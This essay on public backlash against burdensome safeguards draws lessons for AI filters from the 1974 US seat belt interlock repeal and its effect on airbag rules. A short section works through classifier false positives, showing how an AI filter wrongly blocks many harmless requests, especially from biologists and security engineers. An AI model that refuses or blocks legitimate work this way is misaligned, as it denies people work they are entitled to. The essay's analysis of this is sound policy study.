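# Irritating safety measures and the backlash against them: lessons for AI safeguards

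## How a safeguard can provoke a backlash

A safeguard is a device, rule or filter meant to prevent harm. Governments impose speed limits, helmet laws and vaccine mandates, and companies impose filters that keep an AI model from helping someone build a weapon. Almost every safeguard burdens the people subject to it by taking their time or money, reducing their comfort or freedom, or blocking their work. People put up with most of these burdens but occasionally refuse, as American drivers did in 1974 over a device that kept new cars from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts.

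Some people who work on AI safety fear a similar revolt against AI filters. Beyond the loss of a filter, they worry that a safeguard that annoys people could discredit safety work in general and leave people less safe than a milder one would have.

For a safeguard to cause wider damage, each step in a series has to happen. First, the safeguard's burden irritates people. They find workarounds, meaning anything that defeats or avoids the safeguard, from unplugging it to switching to another product. Some of them organise, and private complaints grow into a backlash, which is organised or widespread opposition that aims to remove or weaken the safeguard. The government or company gives in and repeals it. The last step is spillover, which is damage to protections, powers or institutions other than the original safeguard.

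If a strict safeguard is repealed, it can end up preventing fewer injuries than a milder one would have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict safeguard prevents 100 injuries a year and a milder one prevents 60. Over five years the milder one prevents 300. The strict one prevents 500 if it survives, but only 100 if the legislature repeals it after a year without replacing it. The strict one therefore prevents more injuries on average only if the chance of repeal is below one in two. If repeal also weakens some other protection, causing 200 more injuries, the chance of repeal has to be below one in three. So the fear of backlash is at least coherent. Whether it is realistic depends on how often each step leads to the next, and any step may fail to.

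### Irritation, and how it fades

The standard explanation of why restrictions annoy people is reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that a person feels someone has taken away. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on the research since then, describes the process in four steps. A person believes they are free to do something, something threatens or removes that freedom, the person feels reactance, and the person tries to get the freedom back. A freedom counts only if people know they have it and feel able to use it, so a rule against something nobody had thought of doing should provoke very little reactance.

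People may try to regain a freedom by doing the forbidden thing more than before, which Brehm called the boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which underage American students drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People may also encourage others to do the forbidden thing, or turn against whoever made the rule. This last reaction matters most for spillover, because anger at an agency or a company can outlast the rule. When every attempt fails, people sometimes stop resisting and accept the loss.

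Siegel and Rosenberg have proposed a "reactive spiral", in which a restriction provokes more hostility if it arrives before anger at an earlier one has worn off. If they are right, ten petty restrictions in a week do more damage than the same ten spread over a year. The idea is recent, though, and older experiments suggest that when people can vent their reactance on one message, they may resist the next one less.

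*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses covering 33 studies, found a correlation of .20 between freedom-threatening language and reactance, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Anger was associated with weaker persuasion, at a correlation of −.23. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found results that broadly fit reactance theory but varied considerably between studies. These effects are modest and come from people reading messages. Being told that one "must" drink less is a much smaller imposition than owning a car that will not start, so the figures are a poor guide to how angry a real safeguard can make people.

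Better evidence on actual rules suggests that much of the anger is temporary. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, combined survey data from 49,674 people with six experiments on another 4,629. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), the surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, seat belt laws in the United States and stricter speed limits in the Netherlands. In the experiments, the researchers told half the participants that a measure such as a vaccine mandate or a meat tax was about to start, and the other half that it had been in force for a year. In both the surveys and the experiments, people resisted a coming rule more than an existing one. They focus on what they will personally lose before a rule starts, but once it is in force they think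 less about those losses and see the benefits to society more easily.

Backlash seems to depend partly on whether a restriction is certain. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, had 76 students read about lower city speed limits. Students told that the limits would definitely take effect liked them more than a control group did, while those told that the limits would probably pass but still needed a vote liked them less. Nearly all of the difference came from students who drove often. A second experiment, with 258 Americans, found the same pattern for a ban on using phones while driving, but only when the ban was to apply in the United States rather than India. The samples are small, but Laurin later found something similar outside the laboratory. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably once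 it was in force.

Laurin and colleagues count a restriction as uncertain if it is hard to enforce or if its opponents might get it repealed, although they did not test those versions. If the result carries over, an organised campaign does more than collect existing anger. It also keeps people from getting used to the rule, because they still hope it will be repealed. The survey evidence leaves out safeguards that a backlash ends quickly, before people can get used to them, because pollsters can measure how people feel about a law a year later only if the law lasts a year.

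### From grumbling to repeal

People irritated by a safeguard usually look for a workaround before they turn to politics. Workarounds can make repeal more or less likely. When people quietly bypass a safeguard, it protects fewer of them, which weakens the case for keeping it. But they also have less reason to complain, so the safeguard may survive for years.

Getting from complaint to repeal takes organisation, and political scientists have studied this step most closely. They start from policy feedback, the observation that a policy changes the politics around it. A pension scheme, for example, creates pensioners who vote to defend it. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, studies the opposite case, in which a policy creates its own opponents. *Limiting Policy Backlash* (Patashnik, 2019) traces backlash to either a material loss or a sense that the policy fails to respect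 a group's values or standing. He argues that policies serving diffuse groups, such as consumers, are especially vulnerable because their beneficiaries have little reason or capacity to defend them, while the losers may be few, well funded and highly motivated. Safety rules fit that description well, since people who avoid dying in a crash rarely know which regulation protected them.

Patashnik's later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), argues that for a backlash to occur, opponents must have motives, means and opportunities together, according to a review by SoRelle (2025). The motive comes largely from the policy's design, which determines who loses and how visibly. The means are money, staff, members and the capacity to keep going. The opportunities come from the political system, and the American one offers many because a group that fails with one legislature, court or agency can try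 the next. Patashnik examined backlashes over health care, gun control and immigration, as well as policies that might have provoked a backlash but did not, including the bailout of the savings and loan banks and the extension of welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions.

On this account, diffuse annoyance rarely gets a measure repealed unless someone organises it, whether a lobby or legislators looking for a popular cause. Outright backlash also seems to be uncommon, even where one would expect it. Utrecht University's *From pushback to progress* quotes a researcher who studied public responses to carbon taxes, regulations and phase-outs across the wealthy countries of the OECD and found backlash relatively rare.

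How rare backlash is depends partly on how it is defined. SoRelle argues that Patashnik's definition is too broad. She sees patients' campaigns against the costs of managed-care insurance as ordinary politics, and would reserve the word for groups that fear losing status. Patterson (2023), in *Backlash to Climate Policy*, defines backlash as an abrupt and forceful reaction that often breaks with normal procedure, and traces it to a dispute over whether the policy is legitimate at all. Both definitions would exclude some of the slow, polite lobbying that has removed safeguards. Whether people ended up safer depends less on how the opposition behaved than on which safeguards it removed.

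A successful campaign against a safeguard may end in an amendment rather than a repeal, and even a repeal can be narrow. The backlash can spill over beyond that safeguard if the law that ends it also strips the agency of the power to try again, or if the new coalition stays together and looks for its next target. The simplest way for it to spread is through lost trust. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a June 2026 post in the Interconnects newsletter, accepted an AI model's frustrating but visible filters, but said that a hidden restriction cast doubt on the company's safety policies more widely.

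### Irritation, principle or lobbying

When a safeguard is repealed amid public anger, it is hard to tell from outside whether the cause was irritation with its design, an objection in principle to coercion, or a campaign by an industry with money at stake.

Asking what would have satisfied the opponents helps distinguish irritation with a design from objection to coercion. People who are irritated by a design want a better one, such as a quieter buzzer, a filter with fewer mistakes, or an exemption for parking the car in one's own driveway. People who object to coercion would not be satisfied by a more comfortable version of the same rule, because they want the choice back. Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, surveyed 3,306 Germans and found that enforced limits on carbon-heavy habits would provoke strong objections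 because they restrict freedom, even among people willing to change those habits voluntarily. The limits would place almost no burden on these people, so irritation cannot explain their answer. The finding deserves somewhat less weight because the survey asked about rules that did not yet exist, and Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm found that resistance is highest at that stage. Schmelz and Bowles also concede, in an interview with Mother Jones (2026), that seat belt laws and smoking restrictions have become commonplace.

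An industry that bears the costs of a safeguard wants to be rid of them even when the public is content. *Green Backlash and Fossil Societies* (Mahdavi, 2025) reviews research on how oil and gas companies have obstructed climate policy, and Patashnik cites the business campaign against the new American regulations of the 1970s as a standard example of backlash. Such campaigns work better when they can point to real public annoyance, which is why the causes of backlash so often occur together.

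A gentler design does not protect a policy from opponents who object to something other than its design. Bowles told Mother Jones that people do not feel controlled by a higher price, which suggests that carbon pricing should anger them less than a ban would. Australia still repealed its carbon price within a few years of introducing it in 2011, and Canada ended part of its 2018 scheme in 2025. In both countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), elites led the opposition and spurred public discontent.

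### The arithmetic of false positives

When irritation with a safeguard's design is the real cause of a backlash, a common source of that irritation is false positives, harmless requests or acts that the safeguard wrongly treats as dangerous. Even a very accurate filter can produce far more false positives than correct catches.

A classifier is an automated system that sorts requests into allowed and flagged. Suppose one receives 1,000,000 requests, each from a different person, and 100 of them are harmful. If it catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it blocks 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99% of the roughly 10,100 people it blocks did nothing wrong.

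Most of the people blocked are innocent because harmful requests are rare, and ordinary improvements to the classifier don't change that. If its error rate fell tenfold, to 0.1%, it would still block about 1,000 innocent people while correctly blocking 99 others, so 91% of those it blocked would be innocent. To bring that share down to half, it could wrongly block only about one in 10,000 harmless requests.

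The filter can still be a good one. If each of the 99 requests could have led to a death, blocking them matters far more than avoiding 10,000 moments of annoyance. But the people who are annoyed see only their own blocked request, and they are right that they did nothing to deserve it.

The risk of being wrongly blocked grows with repeated use. If errors were random, someone who sent 100 harmless requests through the original filter would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, errors repeatedly affect people whose legitimate work resembles dangerous work, such as biologists and computer security engineers. In Patashnik's terms, this is a bad group to burden, because they share a grievance, many of them know one another, and they can explain in technical detail what is wrong with the filter.

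### What to ask of each case

A fair verdict on any episode of backlash needs answers to the same few questions.

- What was the burden, and who bore it?
- Did the safeguard work? If it prevented little, its repeal cost little, however loud the quarrel.
- Who organised against it, and would a better design have satisfied them?
- What exactly did the legislature, agency or company repeal: the whole safeguard, or only the part that people hated?
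- What else was lost, in other protections, in legal powers or in trust?
- What would have happened anyway? A government already bent on deregulation, or a company already losing customers, might have dropped the safeguard without any backlash at all.

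## The seat belt ignition interlock of 1973 and 1974

The federal government required ignition interlocks in almost all new cars for about eighteen months from August 15, 1973. American drivers rebelled against the device in 1974, and Congress ended the requirement by large majorities, although belt use in the new cars was roughly double that in the previous year's models.

### How the device worked and how owners beat it

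Cars from 1972 and 1973 had only a buzzer and a flashing light to warn unbelted occupants. Owners silenced them by leaving the belt permanently buckled and tucking it behind the seat, or by knotting it so that it could not retract. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey report for the government, explains that engineers designed the 1974 system to defeat both tricks.

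A sensor in the seat detected when someone sat down, and a second sensor detected whether that person had buckled the belt or pulled it out of its reel. Pulling out more than four inches was enough, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of technologies for raising belt use. A logic circuit let the starter motor turn only if the person sat down first and then buckled or pulled out the belt, so a belt that was already fastened when the driver got in did not count. Unbuckling on the road set off a warning but did not stop the engine.

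The seat sensor responded to weight, so a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. Ford's engineers tried to reduce some of the annoyances. *Ford Ignition Interlock Design Considerations* (Rukavina and Wilke, 1974) describes a restart mode and a filter to cope with people bouncing on the seat.

The interlocks also malfunctioned. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars by telephone, and 19% reported a fault. For 9%, the car would not start even with the belt fastened. About half of the drivers with a fault were still driving without having had it fixed. Faults were more common in older cars. Among people who had driven their car for six months or less, 17% reported one, compared with 26% of those who had driven theirs for 15 to 18 months.

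One driver in three said someone had disabled the interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Men mostly did this themselves, though dealers and mechanics sometimes did it for customers. Another 13% left the system connected but bypassed it by methods such as buckling the belt behind their back, hooking it to the door handle, or starting the engine without sitting on the seat. A further 23% had not disabled the interlock but wanted to, and nearly nine in ten of them had never got around to it. Only 39% had a working interlock and were content to leave it alone.

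### A substitute for airbags

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) at first preferred passive restraints to the interlock. Passive restraints, such as airbags, protect occupants in a crash without any action on their part. NHTSA had good reason to doubt that people would buckle up unprompted. Observers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, had found 16% of drivers wearing lap belts in large metropolitan areas and 9% in small cities. In September 1970 NHTSA rejected interlocks as inconvenient and possibly unsafe, and in March 1971 it ordered passive protection for front seats from August 1973.

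*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Albaum acknowledges that he is not neutral. He had been an officer of an insurance company that supported airbag requirements and a director of the Insurance Institute, which backed the book. But he worked from White House memos, court testimony and the regulatory files.

Most carmakers objected to the passive restraint rule, and Ford promoted the interlock as a cheaper alternative. On April 27, 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company met President Nixon in the Oval Office. Iacocca complained about the cost of safety rules, especially airbags, and Nixon said he would see what he could do. Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman later testified that the president told him to have Transportation Secretary John Volpe stop the airbag regulations. Volpe protested to Nixon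 in writing and in person, without success. Officials then negotiated with the manufacturers, and on October 1, 1971, NHTSA proposed to put off the passive requirement until August 1975 and let carmakers fit interlocks in the meantime.

Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, and Representative John Moss later said that the White House had ordered the interlock option because of this meeting. Albaum found no direct evidence of that. No one mentions interlocks in the intelligible part of the Oval Office tape, and Peugeot, Renault and a seat belt trade association had all suggested them to NHTSA in 1970. Albaum thinks the interlock most likely came out of the bargaining as a way to delay airbags. Douglas Toms, then head of NHTSA, similarly described it as a way to grant the delay while doing something that seemed likely to raise belt use.

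NHTSA offered no research to show that the interlock would work. Albaum writes that none existed, which is nearly true. The agency had run one small trial of its own, which Perel and Ziegler reported in February 1971 in *An Evaluation of a Safety Belt Interlock System*. They fitted prototypes to 18 government Ford Falcons and lent them to federal employees on business trips. They discarded 33 of the 174 questionnaires because the equipment had malfunctioned and 21 because drivers had not filled them in properly. Of the remaining 120 drivers, 95% drove belted and 69% said they would not object if all new cars had to have the device.

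The subjects were unusually willing, as two-thirds said they already wore belts more than half the time in their own cars. That was about twice the national rate, and Perel and Ziegler called for tests on other kinds of people. They also warned that resistance to the interlock might defeat its purpose. Their drivers had already run into most of what the public would later hate: uncomfortable shoulder belts, breakdowns, and having to buckle up to move a car a few feet. Some asked for a switch to turn the interlock off for short distances.

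The industry's enthusiasm faded once the interlock became a real prospect. General Motors and Chrysler had welcomed the delay to airbags but opposed the interlock from the start because they doubted its reliability. Both later petitioned NHTSA to drop it, as did American Motors and Fiat, arguing that breakdowns would anger customers. Ford did not object officially but worried about how the press and public would react. NHTSA's outside advisory committee also opposed it. The agency replied that the fears were speculative and that quality control was the manufacturers' responsibility. By Albaum's account, NHTSA formally adopted the option in February 1972, a year and a half before it took effect, so there was time for a proper trial. The Detroit Bureau, a car news site, has instead blamed a lead time of only six months.

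### Whether it worked

*Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems* (Cohen and Brown, 1973) reported the one larger test before the launch, but it was published only four months before the first interlock cars went on sale, too late to change much. Cohen and Brown fitted rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina, with four systems in turn and hid counters in the trunks to record how often people started the engine and how often they pulled out the belt.

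Renters used the belt on 23% of trips with no reminder and on 51% with the existing buzzer and light. Use was 49% with a new one-piece lap and shoulder belt and a buzzer that checked the order of sitting and buckling, and 56% when the interlock was added. The differences among the last three figures were not statistically significant, and only 94 people took part in the interlock phase. Nearly a third of the renters in every phase said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

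Despite these results, a buzzer probably would not have done nearly as well as the lock on the starter, and the lock was probably not a needless provocation. When the Insurance Institute watched privately owned cars in 1972, it found 18% of drivers belted in cars with buzzers and 16% in cars without, a negligible difference. The Transportation Research Board attributes the contrast with the rental-car results partly to people being less likely to tamper with a rental car than with their own. Rentals are also a poor test of long-term use, because someone who returns a car after a few days has little time to grow tired of the interlock, experience a breakdown or learn from a neighbor which plug to pull to disable it.

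The interlock looked much more effective in observations on ordinary roads. In a 1975 study summarized by the Transportation Research Board, Leon Robertson reported on drivers at 138 sites in and around six cities. Among drivers of 1974 cars, 59% wore some kind of belt and 48% wore both lap and shoulder belts. Among drivers of 1973 cars with the buzzer, the figures were 28% and 7%.

The largest survey covered 19 cities, with 29,751 observations of people in 1974 cars, which had the interlock, and 8,276 in 1973 cars. Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in a follow-up report titled *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, put belt use at about 67% in the 1974 cars and 28% in the 1973 cars. The 67% is an average over a period when use fell steeply. The share of drivers and front passengers in 1974 cars who were wearing both belts fell from 64% in February 1974 to 41% in October and 35% in June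 1975. In 1973 cars, it stayed at a few percent throughout. The fall began in April 1974, four months before the House voted to ban the interlock, so the prospect of repeal did not start it.

Westefeld and Phillips attributed the decline to breakdowns and to drivers who disliked the belts and gradually learned how to get around the system. The people who drove the most had the most to gain from the interlock, but they were also the most likely to disable it. Among those who drove 20,000 miles or more a year, 43% reported a disabled interlock, compared with 28% of those who drove under 10,000.

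Even so, in June 1975 people in 1974 models, which had the interlock, were still more than ten times as likely to be wearing both belts as people in 1973 models. Automotive Fleet, a magazine for managers of company cars, reported a later NHTSA survey that found 29% of people belted in 1974 models and 21% in 1976 models, which had no interlock. The 1974 models had the higher rate even though belt use is normally higher in newer cars.

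Part of the gain came from the one-piece belt, which the 1974 cars also had. It made it impossible to fasten the lap part and leave the shoulder part hanging from the roof. In Fayetteville, 65% of renters with that belt and no interlock said they had used the shoulder part on more than half of their trips, compared with less than 10% with the detachable belts. The interlock raised the share to 80%. The figures for wearing both belts therefore exaggerate the interlock's effect, and the figures for wearing any belt are the fairer measure.

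More belt use should have reduced injuries. A study of North Carolina crashes had found that wearing a lap belt cut serious and fatal injuries by 43%. Combined with Robertson's count, that implies about 15% fewer serious and fatal injuries to drivers of 1974 cars than to drivers of 1973 cars. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the people whom the interlock persuaded to buckle up crashed as often and as badly as everyone else. A University of Michigan study of crashed cars also found that use of the full restraint system was ten times as high in 1974 cars as in 1973 cars, and that the newer belts protected better against severe injury. Repealing the interlock therefore gave up a safeguard that worked.

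### The repeal

Complaints about the interlock began with the first cars that had it. Ed Bobit (1973), editor and publisher of Automotive Fleet, wrote in October that his industry faced its largest group of complaints since carmakers dropped the front vent window. He titled the column "Nader Stinks. Screw Nader." But Nader had attacked the 1971 decision that introduced the interlock, because the decision delayed airbags.

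By October 19, 1973, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock and estimated that over 98% were hostile. The writers called it cumbersome, inconvenient and an infringement of individual rights. Car dealers said it was costing them sales, and the press regularly ran stories of malfunctions.

On August 12, 1974, the House was debating a bill meant mainly to make carmakers repair safety defects for free and to set standards for school buses. Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire Republican, proposed an amendment to forbid any requirement for the interlock or for any belt warning other than a light, and to restrict future airbag rules. Members told stories of stranded motorists and spoke about freedom of choice. John Moss, the California Democrat who led the opposition, concentrated on the airbag clause. He made little effort to save the interlock and told the House that the device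 was the product of White House interference. The amendment passed 339 to 49.

Time reported two weeks later that the "volume and vehemence" of mail from constituents had impressed House members. The business magazine Automotive Fleet urged its readers to write to their senators about the House bill, warning that Nader and NHTSA would certainly make their own views known.

On September 11, the Senate voted 64 to 21 for a motion by James Buckley of New York, a conservative, and Thomas Eagleton of Missouri, a liberal Democrat. The two senators then withdrew it because they had attached it to a highway bill and not to the companion of the House bill. Buckley said the vote had still served its purpose, because the Senate had told its negotiators to accept the House position.

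The final text, section 109 of the Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974 (Public Law 93-492), barred any federal safety standard from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way to comply, but manufacturers could still fit one voluntarily. The law also ruled out any compulsory buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds, and it gave Congress a chance to veto future airbag requirements. NHTSA had 120 days to bring its standard into line. President Gerald Ford signed the act on October 27, 1974, according to the statute. Some sources differ by a day, probably because the White House released his statement on October 28.

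A popular claim is that Congress received more mail about the interlock than about the Saturday Night Massacre of October 20, 1973, when Nixon forced out the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The Truth About Cars' *1974* (2011) went further, claiming in its headline that the interlock had angered more people than Watergate. People who repeat the claim tend not to give a count of the letters on either subject. The best documented figure is NHTSA's 400 letters, but those went to the agency, not to Congress, and the count ended the day before the Massacre. Given Time's report and the size of the votes, the mail to Congress was almost certainly heavy, but the comparison with Watergate remains anecdotal.

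### Irritation, principle and price

In the 19-city telephone survey, 59% of drivers had an unfavorable impression of the interlock and 36% a favorable one. Westefeld and Phillips asked those who had disabled or fooled it why they did so. The most common reasons were inconvenience and physical discomfort, each mentioned by 12% of all drivers, followed by short trips at 11%. Only 5% of all drivers, about one in nine of those who had got around the interlock, said they opposed it on principle. Other answers, such as a general dislike (10%) or a feeling of being trapped (8%), could reflect either practical or principled objections.

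Much of the irritation was with the belts themselves. Only 31% of drivers called the shoulder belt comfortable, and 10% complained that it rubbed across the neck or face. Among drivers who reported no discomfort, 72% usually wore both belts, compared with 7% of those who reported the most. People who disliked a belt could ignore it in a 1973 car, but the interlock made them deal with it every time they started the car. Better belts and an exemption for moving the car in the driveway would have prevented much of this irritation, and NHTSA had heard both suggestions in 1971.

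Still, the survey probably understates how much people objected on principle. Respondents explained why they had tampered with their own cars, and someone who unplugged a sensor because the belt chafed could also believe that the government had no right to interfere. In their second report, Westefeld and Phillips wrote that many people resented the feeling of being forced, and that the more active among them were the ones who wrote to Congress. Some opposition also predated any experience of the device. Bobit was quoting John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* against it before the 1974 models appeared. When the president signed the repeal, he called the interlock both "intensely unpopular" and "an unacceptable governmental intrusion" in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), while urging Americans to keep wearing their belts.

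People seem to have objected to compulsion more than to safety regulation. According to the Transportation Research Board, Americans in a 1978 national survey preferred by two to one that the government require automatic crash protection in new cars rather than force people to buckle up, whether by an interlock or by law. Airbags would have cost them more than the interlock, but they would not have had to do anything to use them.

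Price mattered more to the politicians and the manufacturers than to drivers, and the argument over price was mostly about airbags. Wyman objected to making buyers pay for airbags, which the industry estimated would add $200 to $300 to the price of a car. After the House vote, the heads of General Motors and Ford called for an end to the interlock and to several other safety and pollution rules, arguing that this would hold down car prices. Mother Jones (1977) reported that, according to some anonymous congressional staff, Ford had written the Wyman amendment. The allegation is too thin to rely on, but it is at least plausible, because the amendment gave Ford what it had wanted since 1971. The company had promoted the interlock as an alternative to airbags, and it no longer needed the interlock once Congress was ready to restrict airbags directly.

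The industry did not invent the anger, though. Four manufacturers had petitioned against the interlock before the public had seen it, and NHTSA had turned them down. The change in the following year was that millions of people had to live with the device. The best reading is that most of the pressure came from irritation, which people found more respectable to express as principle. The industry's influence shows mainly in the airbag clauses, which had little to do with motorists' complaints.

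NHTSA had also always regarded the interlock as a stopgap until airbags were ready. Under the 1971 plan, passive restraints were to replace it in August 1975, only about six months after the repeal took effect. Carmakers were pressing to delay that date, so the interlock might have lasted longer without the repeal.

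## What the interlock's repeal did to airbags and later car safety rules

The law that ended the interlock in October 1974 also made it harder for the government to require airbags, and new American cars did not need any automatic crash protection until the late 1980s. Manufacturers' resistance explains more of this delay than the interlock does, since they were fighting airbags before the public had bought any cars with interlocks. Any delay the interlock did cause is a clear case of spillover, because what drivers disliked about it had nothing to do with airbags.

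### What else Congress did in 1974

The House had voted to guarantee manufacturers the option of fitting belts instead of airbags. Some members of the Senate Commerce Committee wanted to make airbags compulsory, according to Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974), and the two chambers compromised. In the final act, Congress let NHTSA require a restraint other than belts if the agency first held a hearing, at which any member of Congress could speak, and then sent the rule to both houses. The rule would fail if both houses passed a resolution against it within 60 days.

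Once a single rule had survived the 60 days, NHTSA could issue later ones without repeating this procedure. Congress had given opponents of airbags an extra chance to stop them but had not banned them.

The act limited compulsory buzzers to eight seconds. It also prohibited dealers and repair shops from disabling safety equipment, but exempted interlocks and continuous buzzers, so mechanics could legally disconnect them in cars already on the road.

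In most other respects the act strengthened car safety law. Its main purpose was to require free repairs and school bus standards, but it also doubled one of the maximum fines to $800,000. It put a fuel system standard into effect and forbade NHTSA to weaken it. A manufacturer that opposed a safety rule because of its cost now had to submit its cost figures. Legislators who were angry enough to ban the interlock were still willing to regulate carmakers more strictly, which is evidence against a general revolt against car safety.

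Later in 1974, Congress also eliminated grants for states that required people to wear seat belts. In 1973 it had let NHTSA add up to 25% to these states' highway safety money. Experience in Australia suggested that such laws could save many lives. After the state of Victoria began fining people for not wearing belts, Albaum reports, belt use reached 75% in metropolitan areas, and deaths of car occupants there fell by 24% in the first nine months.

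The timing suggests, but does not prove, that anger over the interlock contributed to the loss of the grants. It is also unclear whether the grants would have achieved much. Twenty states considered belt laws in 1974, when the money was still available, and none passed one. Only Puerto Rico had such a law. Still, a White House economist wrote in early 1975 that he had heard states had become less interested since the promise of money disappeared.

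### The eight-second chime

NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light that came on for four to eight seconds when the driver turned the key, and a chime that sounded for about as long if the driver had not buckled up. Westefeld and Phillips, who had surveyed interlock owners, tested the new system in 1976. They fitted 818 rental cars with six kinds of reminder and made 5,429 observations of drivers leaving the Phoenix airport. According to the Transportation Research Board, 13.1% of drivers with the standard light and chime wore their belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder, a difference that was not statistically significant.

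Tampering probably does not explain the failure, since these were rental cars. Drivers could wait a few seconds for the noise to stop. The chime was easy to tolerate because it was easy to ignore. It was still the federal standard decades later, in 2004, when the Transportation Research Board could find no evidence on which the choice of a chime had been based.

Congress was only partly to blame for this, because NHTSA retreated further than the law required. The most effective system in the Phoenix test added a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, and a circuit that checked whether the driver had sat down before fastening the belt. The 1974 act limited only buzzers and interlocks, so NHTSA could have required both features. The agency had no test results when it wrote the standard, but it kept the standard after the results came in.

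### Airbags from 1974 to 1984

In March 1974, before the House vote, NHTSA had proposed to require passive restraints from the 1977 model year. It then delayed a final decision, citing the debate over interlocks. In April 1976 James Gregory, the departing head of the agency, recommended requiring passive protection for drivers from the 1980 model year and for front passengers two years later. He expected the public and Congress to react with hostility at first, but thought the safety gains were worth it.

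In December 1976 William Coleman, President Ford's transportation secretary, announced that he was convinced airbags worked and could be made at a reasonable cost. He estimated that passive restraints would save 12,000 lives a year. He still refused to require them, because he thought most Americans would reject them. Congress might then overturn the rule, which he feared would waste hundreds of millions of dollars and undermine trust in safety regulation. Instead, he persuaded Ford and General Motors to agree to offer airbags in a few hundred thousand cars so that the public could get used to them. Earlier that year his department had cited the interlock ban as evidence that many people saw limits to the government's role in forcing them to protect themselves.

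Coleman seems to have misread the public. In a 1976 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, about 80% of people planning to buy a new car preferred protection that required no action from them. The Institute was campaigning for airbags, so its survey deserves some caution, but Gallup found in 1977 that the public supported an airbag requirement by 46% to 37%. Respondents to the 1978 national survey also preferred automatic protection, by two to one.

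Brock Adams, who became transportation secretary under President Carter, reopened the question in March 1977. He argued that the reaction to the interlock was a poor guide, because the interlock had forced people to act and passive restraints would not. Opponents could by then reasonably cite airbag sales from 1974 to 1976. General Motors had sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags, though it could have made 100,000 a year. A Wall Street Journal reporter found that dealers had discouraged buyers, and the company's president later admitted that it "didn't really push" them. But a study for NHTSA found no evidence that the company had lacked commitment, and attributed the low sales to dealers' lack of interest and customers' worries.

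Adams's rule, issued on June 30, 1977, required passive restraints in large cars from September 1981 and in all cars by September 1983. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes. Opponents tried to block the rule through the procedure Congress created in 1974. A resolution to reject it attracted 162 co-sponsors in the House, but a committee there shelved it and the Senate voted it down 65 to 31. The special restriction on airbags had therefore lasted three years. A court challenge also failed in 1979, according to the Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001).

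The new Reagan administration ended the rule during a slump in car sales. Sales of American-made cars dropped from 8.3 million in 1979 to 6.2 million in 1981, and Reagan had promised to reduce regulation. In April 1981 the White House announced that it would relax or remove 35 air quality and safety rules to help the car industry. The package included a one-year delay for passive restraints. In October Raymond Peck, the new head of NHTSA, rescinded the requirement completely.

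The interlock ban had made this easier by removing a safeguard against people leaving automatic belts detached. These belts needed a release so that people could get out in an emergency. In April 1974 NHTSA had decided to allow one on the condition that an interlock and a buzzer would encourage people to reattach the belt. Six months later Congress outlawed that condition, but the release stayed. By 1981 manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in 99% of cars, and most of the belts would be easy to detach. Peck argued that people who had detached an automatic belt would use it no more than an ordinary one, so the rule would cost about $1 billion a year for little probable benefit. NHTSA also rejected belts that could not be detached, partly because it feared another public backlash.

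Peck's prediction was open to doubt. In a 1979 NHTSA study, 81% of drivers of Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts wore them, while only 13% of all drivers wore seat belts. Buyers of those cars may have been unusually keen on belts, but the gap is very large.

Insurers sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the rescission in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983). All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily, because it had never considered simply requiring airbags once it decided that detachable belts would not work. Five of them also held that it had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly. The ruling established that an agency must justify repealing a rule as carefully as adopting one, with reasons that hold up in court. Congress does not have to meet that standard, and it could repeal the interlock in 1974 just because voters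 hated it.

The case went back to the Department of Transportation, where Elizabeth Dole was now secretary. Her 1984 rule phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1, 1986, as the U.S. Department of Justice later told the Supreme Court. But under the rule, the requirement might lapse if two-thirds of Americans lived in states with adequate seat belt laws by April 1989.

### The interlock or the manufacturers

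Albaum supports both explanations for the delay. He writes that the reaction to the interlock hampered airbag regulation for ten years, but in his conclusions he attributes the delay to opposition from American manufacturers. Both could be true, since the manufacturers could use the public's anger, but only the first implies that the delay would have been shorter without the interlock.

Carmakers opposed airbags before the interlock became compulsory. Ford had appealed to President Nixon in 1971, and in June 1973, two months before the interlock requirement took effect, General Motors asked for the passive restraint requirement to be put off indefinitely. In June 1974 all four big American carmakers opposed NHTSA's latest airbag proposal, arguing that airbags were unnecessary because the interlock had tripled belt use. By September the heads of General Motors and Ford were calling for an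 end to the interlock too. The two companies opposed airbags both when the interlock was working and when it was about to go, so the interlock was probably not the reason for their opposition.

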